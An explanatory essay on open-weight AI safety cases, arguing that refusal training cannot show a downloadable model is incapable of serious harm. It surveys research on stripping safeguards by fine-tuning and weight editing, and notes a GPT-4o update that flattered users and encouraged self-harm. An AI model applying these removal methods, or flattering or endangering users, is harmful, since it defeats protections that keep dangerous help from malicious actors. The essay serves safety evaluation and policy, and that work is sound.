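# Why post-training safeguards cannot support the claim that an open-weight AI model is incapable of serious harm

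## What is an inability argument, and what are open weights?

An inability argument is the argument that an AI model could not cause a given serious harm even if somebody removed all of its developer's safeguards. An open-weight model is one whose weights, or numerical parameters, anyone can download, run and change. Developers often make inability arguments about open-weight models because they give up control over the safeguards when they publish the weights, and so have a strong reason to argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous without them.

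### Weights and training

Today's general-purpose AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of small processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, stored as a number called a weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network gets an example wrong, and over enough examples the network learns patterns that no programmer wrote down. The weights store what the model has learned, so a copy of them works as well as the original on a large enough computer.

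The most expensive stage is pretraining, in which the developer trains the network on a vast and varied collection of text, images or audio. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The result is a base model that has broad knowledge but has not yet been trained to behave in any particular way. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) interpret the evidence as suggesting that models gain most of their core knowledge at this stage.

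Post-training comes next and shapes how the model behaves. In one common method, people judge the model's answers, and the developer rewards the model for giving the kind they preferred. Developers also use post-training to make models better at mathematics and programming. Bengio and colleagues report that since early 2025, gains in ability have come increasingly from this stage and from extra computing power when the model is used.

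Refusal training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests, such as those for help with a weapon. Bengio and colleagues list it among the technical safeguards and rate it effective against attempts at misuse, but add that attackers still find ways around it.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a comparatively small amount of data. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiological images to make it better at reading scans. Developers also do much of their refusal training by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights, and it works the same way whoever does it and whether the new data train the model to refuse or to comply.

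### API access and downloadable weights

Under API (application programming interface) access, the model stays on the provider's servers, which run it on users' requests and send back its answers. The provider usually adds other software, such as filters that check requests and answers for dangerous content, and users cannot switch it off. Users can run an open-weight model on whatever hardware they choose. A developer can publish filters along with the weights, and Casper and colleagues think this can be very valuable, but whoever runs the model can leave them out.

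The same applies to changes to the model itself. An API customer cannot change the weights directly. Some providers let customers fine-tune a model on the provider's servers, and researchers have defeated safeguards that way, but the provider can monitor how customers use the service and shut it down. Once the weights are public, no provider can block fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. A safeguard's tamper resistance is how well it survives deliberate changes of this kind.

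An API provider also sees what people do with the model. It can check who its customers are, look for signs of misuse and cut off an account. Nobody can monitor an open-weight model this way, and researchers have trouble finding out even how widely people use one and for what.

A developer also cannot recall open weights that people have already downloaded. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it served from its own machines. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. OpenAI has also published an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, which Casper and colleagues found was being downloaded over 3 million times a month. If OpenAI stopped distributing it, every existing copy would still work.

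Much of what makes open weights hard to manage also makes them appealing. Researchers can examine how a model works without asking permission, as independent safety researchers did with the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, and no single company decides who may build on it. Casper and colleagues cite estimates from 2024 and 2025 that put open models 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. In October 2026, CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported researchers' view that China's embrace of such models is closing its capability gap with the United States. The short lag matters for any claim that an open model is too weak to do serious harm, because if the best closed models reach some dangerous ability this year, a developer of open models may have to consider next year whether its own have reached it.

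### Safety cases

Inability arguments come from the practice of writing safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, trace the idea to energy, petrochemicals and transport, where safety once meant following rules about product design. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules did not push companies to assess the safety of their systems as a whole. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, because the reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. The practice has since spread to aerospace, self-driving cars and defence, and the UK Ministry of Defence requires a safety case for all the equipment it acquires.

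Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into an objective, an argument that the system meets it, evidence for the argument, and a scope, which is the set of conditions under which the safety case holds. In their sketch of a safety case for an AI model, the objective is that the model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The argument is that the model lacks the abilities needed to cause such an event, and the evidence includes test results and expert judgement. The scope is that anyone with a free account can use the model through an API while an automated monitor flags suspected abuse.

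The scope in that sketch also includes a buffer for a year of expected improvement in the prompts and software that people put around the model, and for further training with over a tenth of the computing power used in pretraining. Once progress exceeds the buffer, the developer must write a new safety case. This works for a model behind an API, because the developer can restrict or withdraw the model if the new case fails, but once the weights are published, the new case would come too late to do anything about the copies. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) similarly write in *Safety case template for frontier AI* that the safety case for an openly released system may need more foresight about what could go wrong, because nobody can effectively take the system offline.

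Nobody has settled how safe AI needs to be. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) uses 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe over the period of a deployment. If that period is a year, the figure is ten thousand times higher than the one in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues. Both numbers are illustrations, so the gap shouldn't be read as a disagreement between the two groups, but it does show how little the field has agreed on. Goemans and colleagues decline to give a number because, they argue, nobody can yet measure AI risk reliably enough to check it against one.

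Critics say that safety cases breed false confidence, and Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence of how well they work. One worry is that a developer trying to prove a system safe will leave out reasons to think it is unsafe. An inquiry into the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, proposed "risk cases" instead, to make reviewers look for possible failures. Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators read both a safety case from the developer and a risk case from outside experts trying to refute it.

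### Four kinds of safety argument

Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments that an AI safety case can use into four categories. They illustrate these categories by asking why one might be confident that a robber will not steal a diamond.

- **Inability.** The robber is an infant who cannot walk yet. The AI counterpart is a model too weak to cause the catastrophe in any realistic setting, including an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power.
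- **Control.** The robber is in jail. The model might manage the harm if left to itself, but filters, monitoring or isolation from the outside world prevent it.
- **Trustworthiness.** The robber does not steal. The model is able to do the harm and free enough to do it, but it reliably behaves as its developer intended.
- **Deference.** The head of the security firm says that the diamond is secure. AI advisers at least as credible as human decision-makers vouch for the model. In 2024 Clymer and colleagues judged that existing systems fell far short of that standing.

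The scheme covers both AI systems that cause harm on their own initiative and people who misuse them. For misuse, control and trustworthiness can be grouped as safeguard arguments, in which the model is able to do the harm but refusals, filters, monitoring or access limits stop people from using it that way. Refusal training belongs under trustworthiness because it shapes the model's own behavior, while filters and monitoring are forms of control. Deference adds no independent reason to release a model, because an AI adviser's conclusion that release is safe would have to rest on either the model being too weak to do the harm or its safeguards holding.

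Goemans and colleagues give the most precise definition of inability, which is that the system is not capable of the harm "even absent any safeguards". This definition sets aside refusals, filters and account checks, and considers only what the model can do without them. It also ties the claim to a particular harm. One claim in their worked example on cyberattacks is that the model does not enable a person without technical expertise to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. A model might meet that standard and still be dangerous when used by an expert, or in biology.

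To support the claim that a model is incapable of serious harm, testers give it proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins for the harmful task, and use its failure at them as evidence. That failure is weak evidence unless the testers have made a serious effort at elicitation, which means using prompts, tools or further training to bring out the most the model can do. Some tests use a helpful-only model, a version that does not refuse requests.

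An inability argument also differs from a claim about marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. A developer could concede that its model can do harm and still argue that the release changes little, because equally capable models are already available. Buhl and colleagues allow for safety cases that rest on comparison with other systems. Such a case needs different evidence and does not show whether the model is weak.

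The families also differ in whether they require secured weights. Clymer and colleagues list secured weights as a prerequisite for both control and trustworthiness arguments. Control arguments need them because anyone who has the weights can run the model without the control measures. Inability arguments do not have this prerequisite. They must hold for an unrestricted model, and the example Clymer and colleagues give is a model that its developer has open-sourced.

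### Why early safety cases were expected to rest on inability

When researchers began sketching safety cases for AI in 2024, they expected the first ones to rely mainly on inability arguments. Goemans and colleagues call inability the simplest and best understood of the arguments, and they observed that developers were already relying on it, explicitly or not. Companies had based their safety frameworks on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer or a rule requires stronger protections. A company that tested its model, found it below every threshold and released it was implicitly making an inability argument. Buhl and colleagues add that evaluators already had tests for dangerous abilities, though flawed ones, while the methods for supporting other kinds of argument were far less developed and untested in practice.

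Nobody in this literature expected inability arguments to work indefinitely. As models improve, one will eventually become capable of serious harm, and its developer will then need another reason to call it safe. Clymer and colleagues give tests for dangerous abilities their highest rating for practicality and for the strength of the evidence they can provide, but their lowest for scalability. They reason that a system able to automate half of the cognitive work in a large economy would probably have some dangerous abilities too.

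Developers of some leading models can already no longer rely on an inability argument. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices in developing biological weapons. These companies can use a safeguard argument instead as long as they keep the weights on their servers. That option is not open to a developer who plans to publish the weights, so its case depends more on the inability argument and the evidence for it.

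Refusal rates are easy to measure and often high, but they describe the model with its safeguards in place. The safety gap is the difference between the harmful tasks a model does with its safeguards and those it does without them, and a refusal rate alone does not show how large that gap is. If a developer reports that its model refuses nearly all dangerous requests and publishes the weights, it has not shown what the model can do once the safeguards are removed.

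## Why can refusals not show that a downloadable model lacks an ability?

A refusal rate describes a model with its safeguards in place. Whether refusals are also some evidence of what the model cannot do depends on what a developer must show to establish inability.

Clymer and colleagues give the standard form of an inability argument as six premises. If refusals are evidence of inability, they have to support at least one of these:

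1. A red team, meaning a group of testers who take the attacker's side, has worked out how people or the model itself could cause the harm if nothing restricted the model.
2. The red team has designed proxy tasks such that a model unable to do them would also be unable to carry out those plans.
3. The model fails the proxy tasks even after the testers fine-tune it to do them.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the model has at the tasks.
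5. The model will go on failing while it is in use, even as it learns or as people modify it.
6. The red team is good enough at finding dangerous plans to stand comparison with real users and with the model.

### What refusals add to each premise

The red team has to assume the model is unrestricted when it lists plans. Clymer and colleagues give the example of terrorists asking a chatbot for detailed instructions for a bioweapon. If the red team crossed this plan off because the chatbot refuses such requests, it would be describing a restricted model and would have to put the plan back before the weights were made public.

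For that plan, Clymer and colleagues suggest using a set of questions about bioweapon development as the proxy task. A worrying model would get more than 50% right. The premise about proxy tasks links these questions to the harm. Testers can support it with expert opinion, or with experiments of the kind Goemans and colleagues propose, in which people of different skill levels try the same tasks with only internet search to help them. This support does not depend on whether the model is willing to answer. But the premise only allows an inference from "cannot do the proxy task" to "cannot do the harm", and a refusal shows only that the model did not do the proxy task.

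Goemans and colleagues worry that developers under commercial pressure will make their model look safe by choosing proxy tasks that it happens to be bad at. A model with thorough refusal training scores badly on any task that looks dangerous because it refuses them, so its developer could get the same result without picking tasks selectively.

A developer can prove that a model has an ability by demonstrating it, but a model that does badly on a test may have abilities that the test failed to reveal. Clymer and colleagues therefore want the testers to fine-tune the model on the proxy tasks. For example, the red team can do the tasks themselves and train the model on their demonstrations, which teaches it to attempt the tasks and makes it less likely to refuse. If the model still fails, the developer has evidence of inability, and that evidence is equally good whether the model originally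 refused almost everything or nothing.

Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, use the same standard in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Under the framework, testers should judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it through fine-tuning. They may assess a proprietary model as the provider means to run it, with its refusal training and monitoring in place.

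When the argument that a model lacks an ability relies on fine-tuning to bring out the model's full ability, refusals can only weaken the argument. Fine-tuning can fail for ordinary reasons, such as too few demonstrations or demonstrations of a method that doesn't suit the model. If the model still refuses many of the questions after fine-tuning, the testers have direct evidence that the training did not work, and they can't rely on the failing score.

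The premise about later modification is harder to defend for published weights. Clymer and colleagues offer two ways to support it. A developer can keep checking the model's abilities after release, which they say requires secured weights, or it can forecast those abilities and show a margin of safety. Only the second is possible once the weights are published. To measure the margin, testers can try the model on easier versions of the dangerous task, because a model that fails even those is probably far from being able to do the task itself. Refusals interfere with this measurement, since a refused easy question and a refused hard one both count as failures. The premise also has to cover modifications that remove the refusals.

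Clymer and colleagues say that a developer must work out who the malicious users might be, what resources they have and how motivated they are. A red team that stops at a refusal gives up sooner than many attackers would. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026. The study reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused cybersecurity tasks, mainly those that involved reverse engineering. The testers got past these refusals by repeating the tasks a small number of times, and did not have to change the weights. AISI adds that it made no special effort to draw out the models' abilities and has probably slightly underestimated what the open models can do.

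So refusals support none of the six premises, and they make some of them harder to establish. If anything, heavy refusal training is weak evidence that a model has dangerous abilities, since developers have the most reason to invest in such training when they suspect that the model could be dangerous.

### Two models with nearly the same score

A high refusal rate can leave much of a model's ability unmeasured, as an invented example shows. Suppose a developer tests two models, A and B, on 200 questions about a dangerous subject. The questions require written answers, so guessing earns almost no points. The red team has set a threshold of 50% and argues that a model scoring below it knows too little to help with the harm. Both models refuse 98% of the questions, so each attempts only four.

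| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions refused | 196 | 196 |
| Questions attempted | 4 | 4 |
| Share of attempted questions answered correctly | 62% | 20% |
| Measured score on all 200 questions | 1.24% | 0.4% |
| Score on all 200 questions without refusals | 62% | 20% |

The measured score is the share of questions the model attempts multiplied by the share of those it gets right. Averaged over many runs, A would score 0.02 × 0.62, or 1.24%, and B would score 0.02 × 0.20, or 0.4%. In a single run, A would usually get two or three questions right and B none or one, but in about one run in six B would do at least as well as A. Both scores are so far below the 50% threshold that the developer could report either as a comfortable pass. Without refusals, A would answer 124 of the 200 questions correctly, which is above the threshold, and B would answer 40, which is well below it.

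The test could not have flagged A, because a model that refuses 98% of the questions can't score above 2%, even if it knows every answer. A would also have passed at a much lower refusal rate. Refusing just over 19% of the questions would have been enough, because 62% of the remaining 81% is about half, which is the threshold.

Scoring only the four questions that the model answered would be unreliable, because four is far too few. Although A is well above the threshold on the full set, it would fail to get more than half of the four right in 49% of runs. The four are also unlikely to be a fair sample, because a model presumably answers the questions that look most innocent.

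That last point matters because the example assumes that refusals are unrelated to how hard a question is. If the refused questions are harder, 62% is too high and A might belong below the threshold. The example also assumes that removing the refusals doesn't reduce ability. A would reach the 50% threshold only after losing almost a fifth of its 62% accuracy, so a small loss would not matter but a large one would. Experiments are needed to measure how much ability models lose. Dropping either assumption changes the estimate of A's ability, but 1.24% would still not be a good estimate.

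B's result is not enough to show inability either, because B scored 20% before anyone had fine-tuned it on the task. The developer would still have to show that fine-tuning does not raise the score above the threshold.

### Safeguard arguments and secured weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights also cannot use refusals in a safeguard argument instead of an inability argument. Refusals could have counted in a trustworthiness or control argument, but Clymer and colleagues make secured weights a prerequisite of both.

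The prerequisite is less obvious for trustworthiness than for control, because refusal training is stored in the weights and copied with them. But a trustworthiness argument has two parts. The developer tests the model in many circumstances and finds that it follows some rule, such as never helping with weapons, then argues that it will follow the rule for as long as it is in use. Anyone who can retrain the model can make the second part false. The test results still hold for the version the developer tested, but a downloader can run a retrained version instead.

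Open weights weaken the second part even if nobody retrains the model. Clymer and colleagues describe a "pushover" model, which follows its rules when people make little effort to manipulate it but breaks them when people try hard. As one defence, they suggest that a provider stop users from practising by locking their accounts after failed attempts, for longer each time. But someone who runs a private copy can try as often as they like.

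AISI notes that refusal training remains available to a developer after release, but that people with access to the weights can often reverse it easily. Tse and colleagues call safety training the only mitigation that still applies once the weights are released, and conclude that the remaining risk depends largely on whether the effects of safety training survive further training.

A developer could try to build refusals that survive tampering. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can at best make this onerous. If they are right, the developer of a tamper-resistant model could make an argument about how much work misuse takes. That argument could be useful, but it would not show that the model is unable to do the harm.

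*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which opposes restrictions on open models, objects that API models also lose their safeguards when providers let users fine-tune them. That is a reason to doubt refusals in those API models too, and it doesn't make refusals in open models any more reliable.

### Users who cannot or will not remove the safeguards

A more practical defence of refusals is that most people who download a model have neither the skill nor the wish to retrain it, so for them the refusals stay in place. Bengio and colleagues grant that many users lack the skill or the incentive, but they remain concerned about highly motivated malicious actors.

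The defence would work if every user had to remove the safeguards personally. In fact one capable person can do it and share the result. Tse and colleagues sort the people who might misuse a model into four tiers:

- ordinary users, who rely on ready-made tools
- skilled developers with modest hardware
- professional teams that can retrain a whole model
- actors with resources comparable to those of the original developer

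They think how these tiers interact matters more than any one of them. A professional team can strip the safeguards and publish the altered model, which ordinary users can then download and run with no special skill.

Sharing also lowers the cost of removal per user. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives 200 dollars as the upper limit on the computing cost for one large model. Even if removal cost 1,000 dollars, that would be 10 cents per person if 10,000 people downloaded the altered version. At a million dollars, it would be 100 dollars per person, although far fewer people could afford to pay for the original removal.

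The risk depends on the chance that anyone removes the safeguards and publishes the result, not on the share of users who would. Suppose that 1,000 people are able to remove them, and that each independently has a one in a thousand chance of doing so. The chance that at least one person does is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63%, even though 99.9% of the group can be expected to leave the safeguards alone. If each person's chance is one in a hundred, the figure rises above 99.9%. These numbers are made up, but the thousands of altered text models that Casper and colleagues mention suggest that many people are willing to remove safeguards.

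Clymer and colleagues reject the same formula in another setting, where many groups of AI systems are running and any one of them might cause a catastrophe. They do so partly because a developer that notices a failed attempt can tighten its precautions before the next one. A developer that has published a model's weights can't do this, because it can't see the failed attempts and couldn't take the model back even if it could.

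The objection is stronger for the largest models. Tse and colleagues point out that fine-tuning and running these models takes substantial computing power and expertise, and they expect well-resourced actors to account for most of the risk. Many people can share one retrained model, but each still has to pay to run it.

AISI estimated the cost of having a model work through a long simulated attack on a company network, at developers' advertised prices. A run of 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes, would cost about 46 dollars for Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and 1.19 dollars for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Those prices are for the original models on a commercial service. Someone with an altered copy would have to rent machines or find a host willing to run it, and might pay a good deal more. Even so, running costs alone seem unlikely to stop an organised criminal group from using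 models like these.

Refusals also do some good in the original release. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, from August 2025, says that filters and other safeguards that developers supply alongside the weights help to prevent accidental harm and misuse by unsophisticated people, even though anyone can disable them. The same reasoning applies to refusals. A person who asks for something dangerous on impulse may give up when the model declines, and a business that builds a product on the model starts with a better-behaved one. Developers therefore have a good reason to train a model to refuse before they publish it, and they can fairly count the benefit in an estimate of overall risk. But the people who look for an altered copy are the ones most likely to intend harm, and the original model's refusals do not limit what that copy can do for them.

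### When an open-weight model does have an inability argument

Some open-weight models are too weak to do serious harm whatever anyone does to them, and a developer may be able to make a sound inability argument for such a model. Clymer and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, which they consider unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They add that it is hard to rule out later advances in the software around a model that would make it dangerous, so they ask for a large margin of safety.

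Model B might be another such case. Suppose that the testers removed its refusals, fine-tuned it on the task as well as they could, and found that it still scored only 25%. If the proxy questions were well chosen and the red team was competent, the developer would have a serious argument for publishing the weights. That argument would be just as good if B had never had refusal training. If a developer's argument would fail for the same model without its refusals, it is a safeguard argument, even if the developer calls it something else.

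Several bodies agree that testers should evaluate the model after it has been altered. AISI calls testing a model's worst-case abilities under hostile fine-tuning a crucial step for open-weight releases. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also describes analyzing the harm a model could do after malicious fine-tuning as necessary, though it says that nobody yet knows how to estimate worst-case behavior rigorously. A developer that does everything asked of it will therefore still be somewhat uncertain about the result, and that uncertainty matters more the closer the model is to the threshold.

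*Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposes four evaluation practices suited to open-weight models and reviews how developers evaluated 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Developers followed all four practices for only one family, and followed none of them for most families.

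## Does safety training remove dangerous abilities or only suppress them?

The example of models A and B assumed that a model keeps its abilities when somebody removes its refusals. Whether real models do depends on what safety training does to them. One hypothesis is that training a model to decline questions about weapons removes some of what it knows about weapons. The other is that the knowledge stays in the weights and the model only learns not to share it.

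Developers of open-weight models have reason to hope that safety training removes dangerous abilities. If refusal training removed a model's dangerous knowledge, the model would still lack it after someone retrained it to comply, so developers could more easily argue that the model is incapable of serious harm.

The hypotheses predict different results when someone fine-tunes the model to comply. If an ability is gone, relearning it should take about as much data and training as learning it did, and the model should improve only on topics the new data cover. If the ability is suppressed, it should return quickly, even on topics the new data never mention, and the model's general skill should survive because nothing has to be rebuilt.

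Researchers can also edit the weights directly, without training the model on new answers. This is a cleaner test because such an edit can't teach the model chemistry. If the model then answers chemistry questions correctly, the knowledge was already in its weights.

### Why refusal training may leave knowledge in place

According to Casper and colleagues' reading of the evidence, models learn most of what they know in pretraining. Meta reports in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that it pretrained its largest Llama 3 model on 15.6 trillion tokens. Refusal training uses far less data and rewards the model for declining harmful requests. The model can earn that reward by making a small change to how it begins its answers. Refusal training doesn't penalise the model for still knowing the chemistry behind a request it declines, and the model also needs that chemistry to answer students' homework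 questions. Developers can try to erase knowledge with methods known as unlearning, but ordinary refusal training doesn't attempt this.

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) tested whether fine-tuning removes a model's abilities, using small models whose inner workings they could inspect. They trained the models on simple artificial tasks, such as counting letters, then fine-tuned them to do something else. The original ability was usually still there. Fine-tuning had made it seem to disappear by adding a minimal change on top of it, which they call a "wrapper". A few steps of training on a related task brought the ability back. These tasks are much simpler than explaining how to make a toxin, so the study makes the mechanism plausible but doesn't show that it holds for large chat models.

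*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared safety-trained chat models with their base models and found that the training had mostly changed the probabilities of the first few words of an answer. The two versions behaved much more alike later in the answer. Even a base model with no safety training tended to keep refusing if its answer began with the opening words of a refusal. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that refusals in the chat models they examined depended largely on a single pattern in the models' internal activity. If so little of a model is responsible for its refusals, that helps explain how someone could disable them and leave the rest of the model alone.

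Developers increasingly use post-training to add new abilities, which complicates this account. A current model's skill at long programming tasks, for example, may depend less on pretraining than its knowledge of biology does. Refusal training is no more likely to erase that skill as a result. But retraining a model to comply might damage skills that the developer added late, and only measurements can show whether it does.

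### The first results and the Safety Gap Toolkit

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* gives a short history of the first measurements of how easily safety training can be removed, which date from 2023. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a large open-weight model from Meta, at a computing cost of no more than 200 dollars. Yang and colleagues did something similar with only about 100 examples. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples, or even on harmless data, could weaken a model's refusals.

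The small amounts of data and money needed to undo safety training are much better evidence that it suppresses dangerous abilities than that it removes them. But a model that has stopped refusing may still give useless answers, so a proper test has to measure what the model can do as well as whether it refuses.

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured both. They work at FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does AI safety research, and they studied ten models. Five were Llama-3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, and five were Qwen-2.5 models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion. The group removed safeguards by fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests paired with compliant answers, by fine-tuning on harmless data, and by editing the weights without training. They measured three things before and after:

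- **Knowledge.** The models took a public multiple-choice test of nearly 4,000 questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are harmless in themselves but stand in for dangerous knowledge. To keep refusals out of the score, the group counted whichever option the model rated most probable, even if a refusal was more probable still.
- **Compliance.** The group put 1,111 openly dangerous questions to the models, about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and used another AI model to judge whether each answer complied.
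- **Answer quality.** Another model graded their answers to 100 harmless trivia questions.

In the Llama family, accuracy on the biology questions rose with model size, from around 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. Removing the safeguards did not significantly change accuracy, but it raised compliance with dangerous biology requests from typically under 5% to as much as 95%. The 70-billion-parameter model was an exception, because it complied far more often than the others even with its safeguards in place.

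The original models' accuracy is the most direct evidence that safety training does not remove dangerous abilities. The 405-billion-parameter model got about 85% of the biology questions right after Meta had trained it to refuse harmful requests, so the training can't have erased much of the biology that the test covers. *MAIAM* argues that evaluating a released model reveals little about the altered versions that other people make from it. That is true of refusals, but the knowledge scores were nearly the same before and after the models were altered, so a test that keeps refusals out of the score can reveal a good deal about the altered versions.

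Dombrowski and colleagues estimate the safety gap by multiplying accuracy by compliance. Most of the original Llama models stay below 0.05 on this measure whatever their size, while the altered versions score higher the larger they are. An altered model that complies with 95% of requests would score 0.52 with 55% accuracy and 0.81 with 85% accuracy. The gap therefore widens mainly because larger models answer more accurately. A developer who tested only the original models would see almost no change with size, because the models' refusals hide the difference.

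The product exaggerates what small models can do. Each question has four options, so a model that guessed at random would get 25% right and would score 0.24 if it complied with 95% of requests. After a standard correction for guessing, accuracy is about 40% for the smallest Llama model and about 80% for the largest. Dangerous knowledge therefore roughly doubles across the family, a steeper rise than the uncorrected product shows.

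The group acknowledges several other limits. It tested only two model families, which is too few to establish a general pattern, and both had ordinary safeguards that were not designed to resist tampering. For the largest Llama model, the group had to fine-tune a compressed copy and could not carry out the direct edit. The product also combines willingness to answer one set of questions with accuracy on another, so it would overestimate the danger if models are worse at the openly dangerous questions. It could also underestimate the danger. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, FAR.AI's own summary, notes that its small datasets may not bring out everything a model can do.

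### Tests on more models

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest set of tests since then. It covers 21 models from the Llama-3, Qwen3 and Mistral families, all with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Some were base models, and five had extra protection against tampering. The researchers tried nine kinds of alteration on each model, searching through 40 settings for each kind, and kept the most harmful version that had lost no more than 10% of its score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning.

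The harmfulness scale runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far an answer complied and how specific and convincing it was. All 21 models had at least one altered version that scored above 0.74, and the unprotected models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90. In early tests, two larger models with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.93.

Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 before anyone altered it, so alteration explains only part of its final score of 0.90. A convincing answer can still be wrong, which is one reason Hossain and colleagues insisted on the 10% limit.

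Another of their experiments helps check the removal hypothesis. They fine-tuned models on harmless data, and the models' answers became more harmful with very little loss of ability. Harmless data don't contain instructions for doing harm, so whatever the models added to their answers came from what they already knew.

The other check compares each post-trained model with its own base model after the same alterations. If post-training had removed dangerous abilities, the post-trained model should end up less harmful. Qwen3-4B did, averaging 0.76 against 0.84 for its base model, partly because it still refused more often and partly because its answers were poorer. In the Llama family, the post-trained models ended up more harmful than their base models because they gave better answers. The Qwen result comes closest to evidence of removal in the study, but the effect is small, and Alibaba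 has not disclosed enough about its post-training for anyone to attribute the effect to safety training.

A model that answers a question may still be unable to carry out a task. In *Refusal Steering Creates Capable and Dangerous Agents*, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore tested models as agents, which take a series of actions using software tools. They edited the weights of models from four open-weight families without retraining them. Before the edits, the models refused between 29% and 85% of the tasks in AgentHarm, a collection of harmful multi-step tasks. Afterwards, they refused between 0% and 3%. The edited gpt-oss-120b completed 73% of the harmful tasks. In *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI had separately retrained a copy of this model to be as dangerous as possible.

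The edited models largely kept their general knowledge, accuracy in using tools and knowledge of hazardous procedures. In three of the four model families, they also kept their resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. This resistance is also a safety behavior, so the edit seems to have disabled refusals quite selectively.

Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit, tested more than 130 models with hundreds of requests a terrorist might make. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, open-weight models did about as well as closed ones on these safety tests, but models stripped of their refusals failed every time. Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 out of 100 in its original form and about 3 after its refusals were removed. These scores measure whether a model gives people what they ask for, not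 whether anyone could act on the answer.

There is less evidence for models released in 2026, and much of it comes from people with an interest in the result. Nous Research, an American AI company, says it fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B on 52.8 million tokens and cut the share of answers containing Chinese state propaganda from 22% to 1%, without making the model worse at agentic tasks. Cybernews' *Americans re-educated Alibaba's AI to say things China usually censors* quotes the company as calling the original bias "applied late" and "applied thin". Political answers aren't dangerous abilities, so this supports only the general point that fine-tuning can quickly undo behavior that a developer added in post-training.

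### How much ability does removal cost?

The best evidence on the other side is that fine-tuning can reduce a model's abilities. When Hossain and colleagues dropped the 10% limit and looked only for the most harmful answers, Qwen3-8B fell from 59% to 18% on the general test after one kind of fine-tuning. A model damaged that badly might agree to everything but be of little use. Dombrowski and colleagues found a milder loss in their fine-tuned Llama models. The grading model typically rated these models' answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse than the original models' answers, although the loss shrank as the models got larger.

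Removing the safeguards doesn't always cause a loss like this. The Llama models that Dombrowski and colleagues edited directly, without training, answered the trivia questions about as well as the originals, and the edited agents also kept most of their skills. If dangerous abilities depended on the safeguards, every way of removing the safeguards should reduce them, so the damage more likely comes from fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of examples. Someone who wants a useful model can choose a less damaging method, or try many settings and keep the best result, as in the 40-setting searches.

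A 10% loss would bring model A from the earlier example down from 62% to about 56%, still above the 50% threshold. A loss in the same proportion as Qwen3-8B's worst case would leave it at 19%. A developer can't base an inability argument on the 19% figure, because that would mean assuming that everyone who alters the model does it badly. These estimates are rough because nobody knows how closely losses on a general test match losses on a dangerous one. However, Hossain and colleagues found that when the general score fell by at least 10%, scores for mathematics, programming, conversation and following instructions each fell by at least 10% too in 79% to 89% of cases.

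These measurements are weaker evidence about the largest current models. An altered model might keep its knowledge of biology but lose some of the skill it gained in post-training at tasks lasting many hours, and the knowledge tests would not detect that loss. The results on harmful agent tasks suggest that a severe loss is unlikely, at least for the four families tested. They don't rule out a moderate loss on harder tasks, which could bring a model that was just above a capability threshold below it.

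### How far has removal spread?

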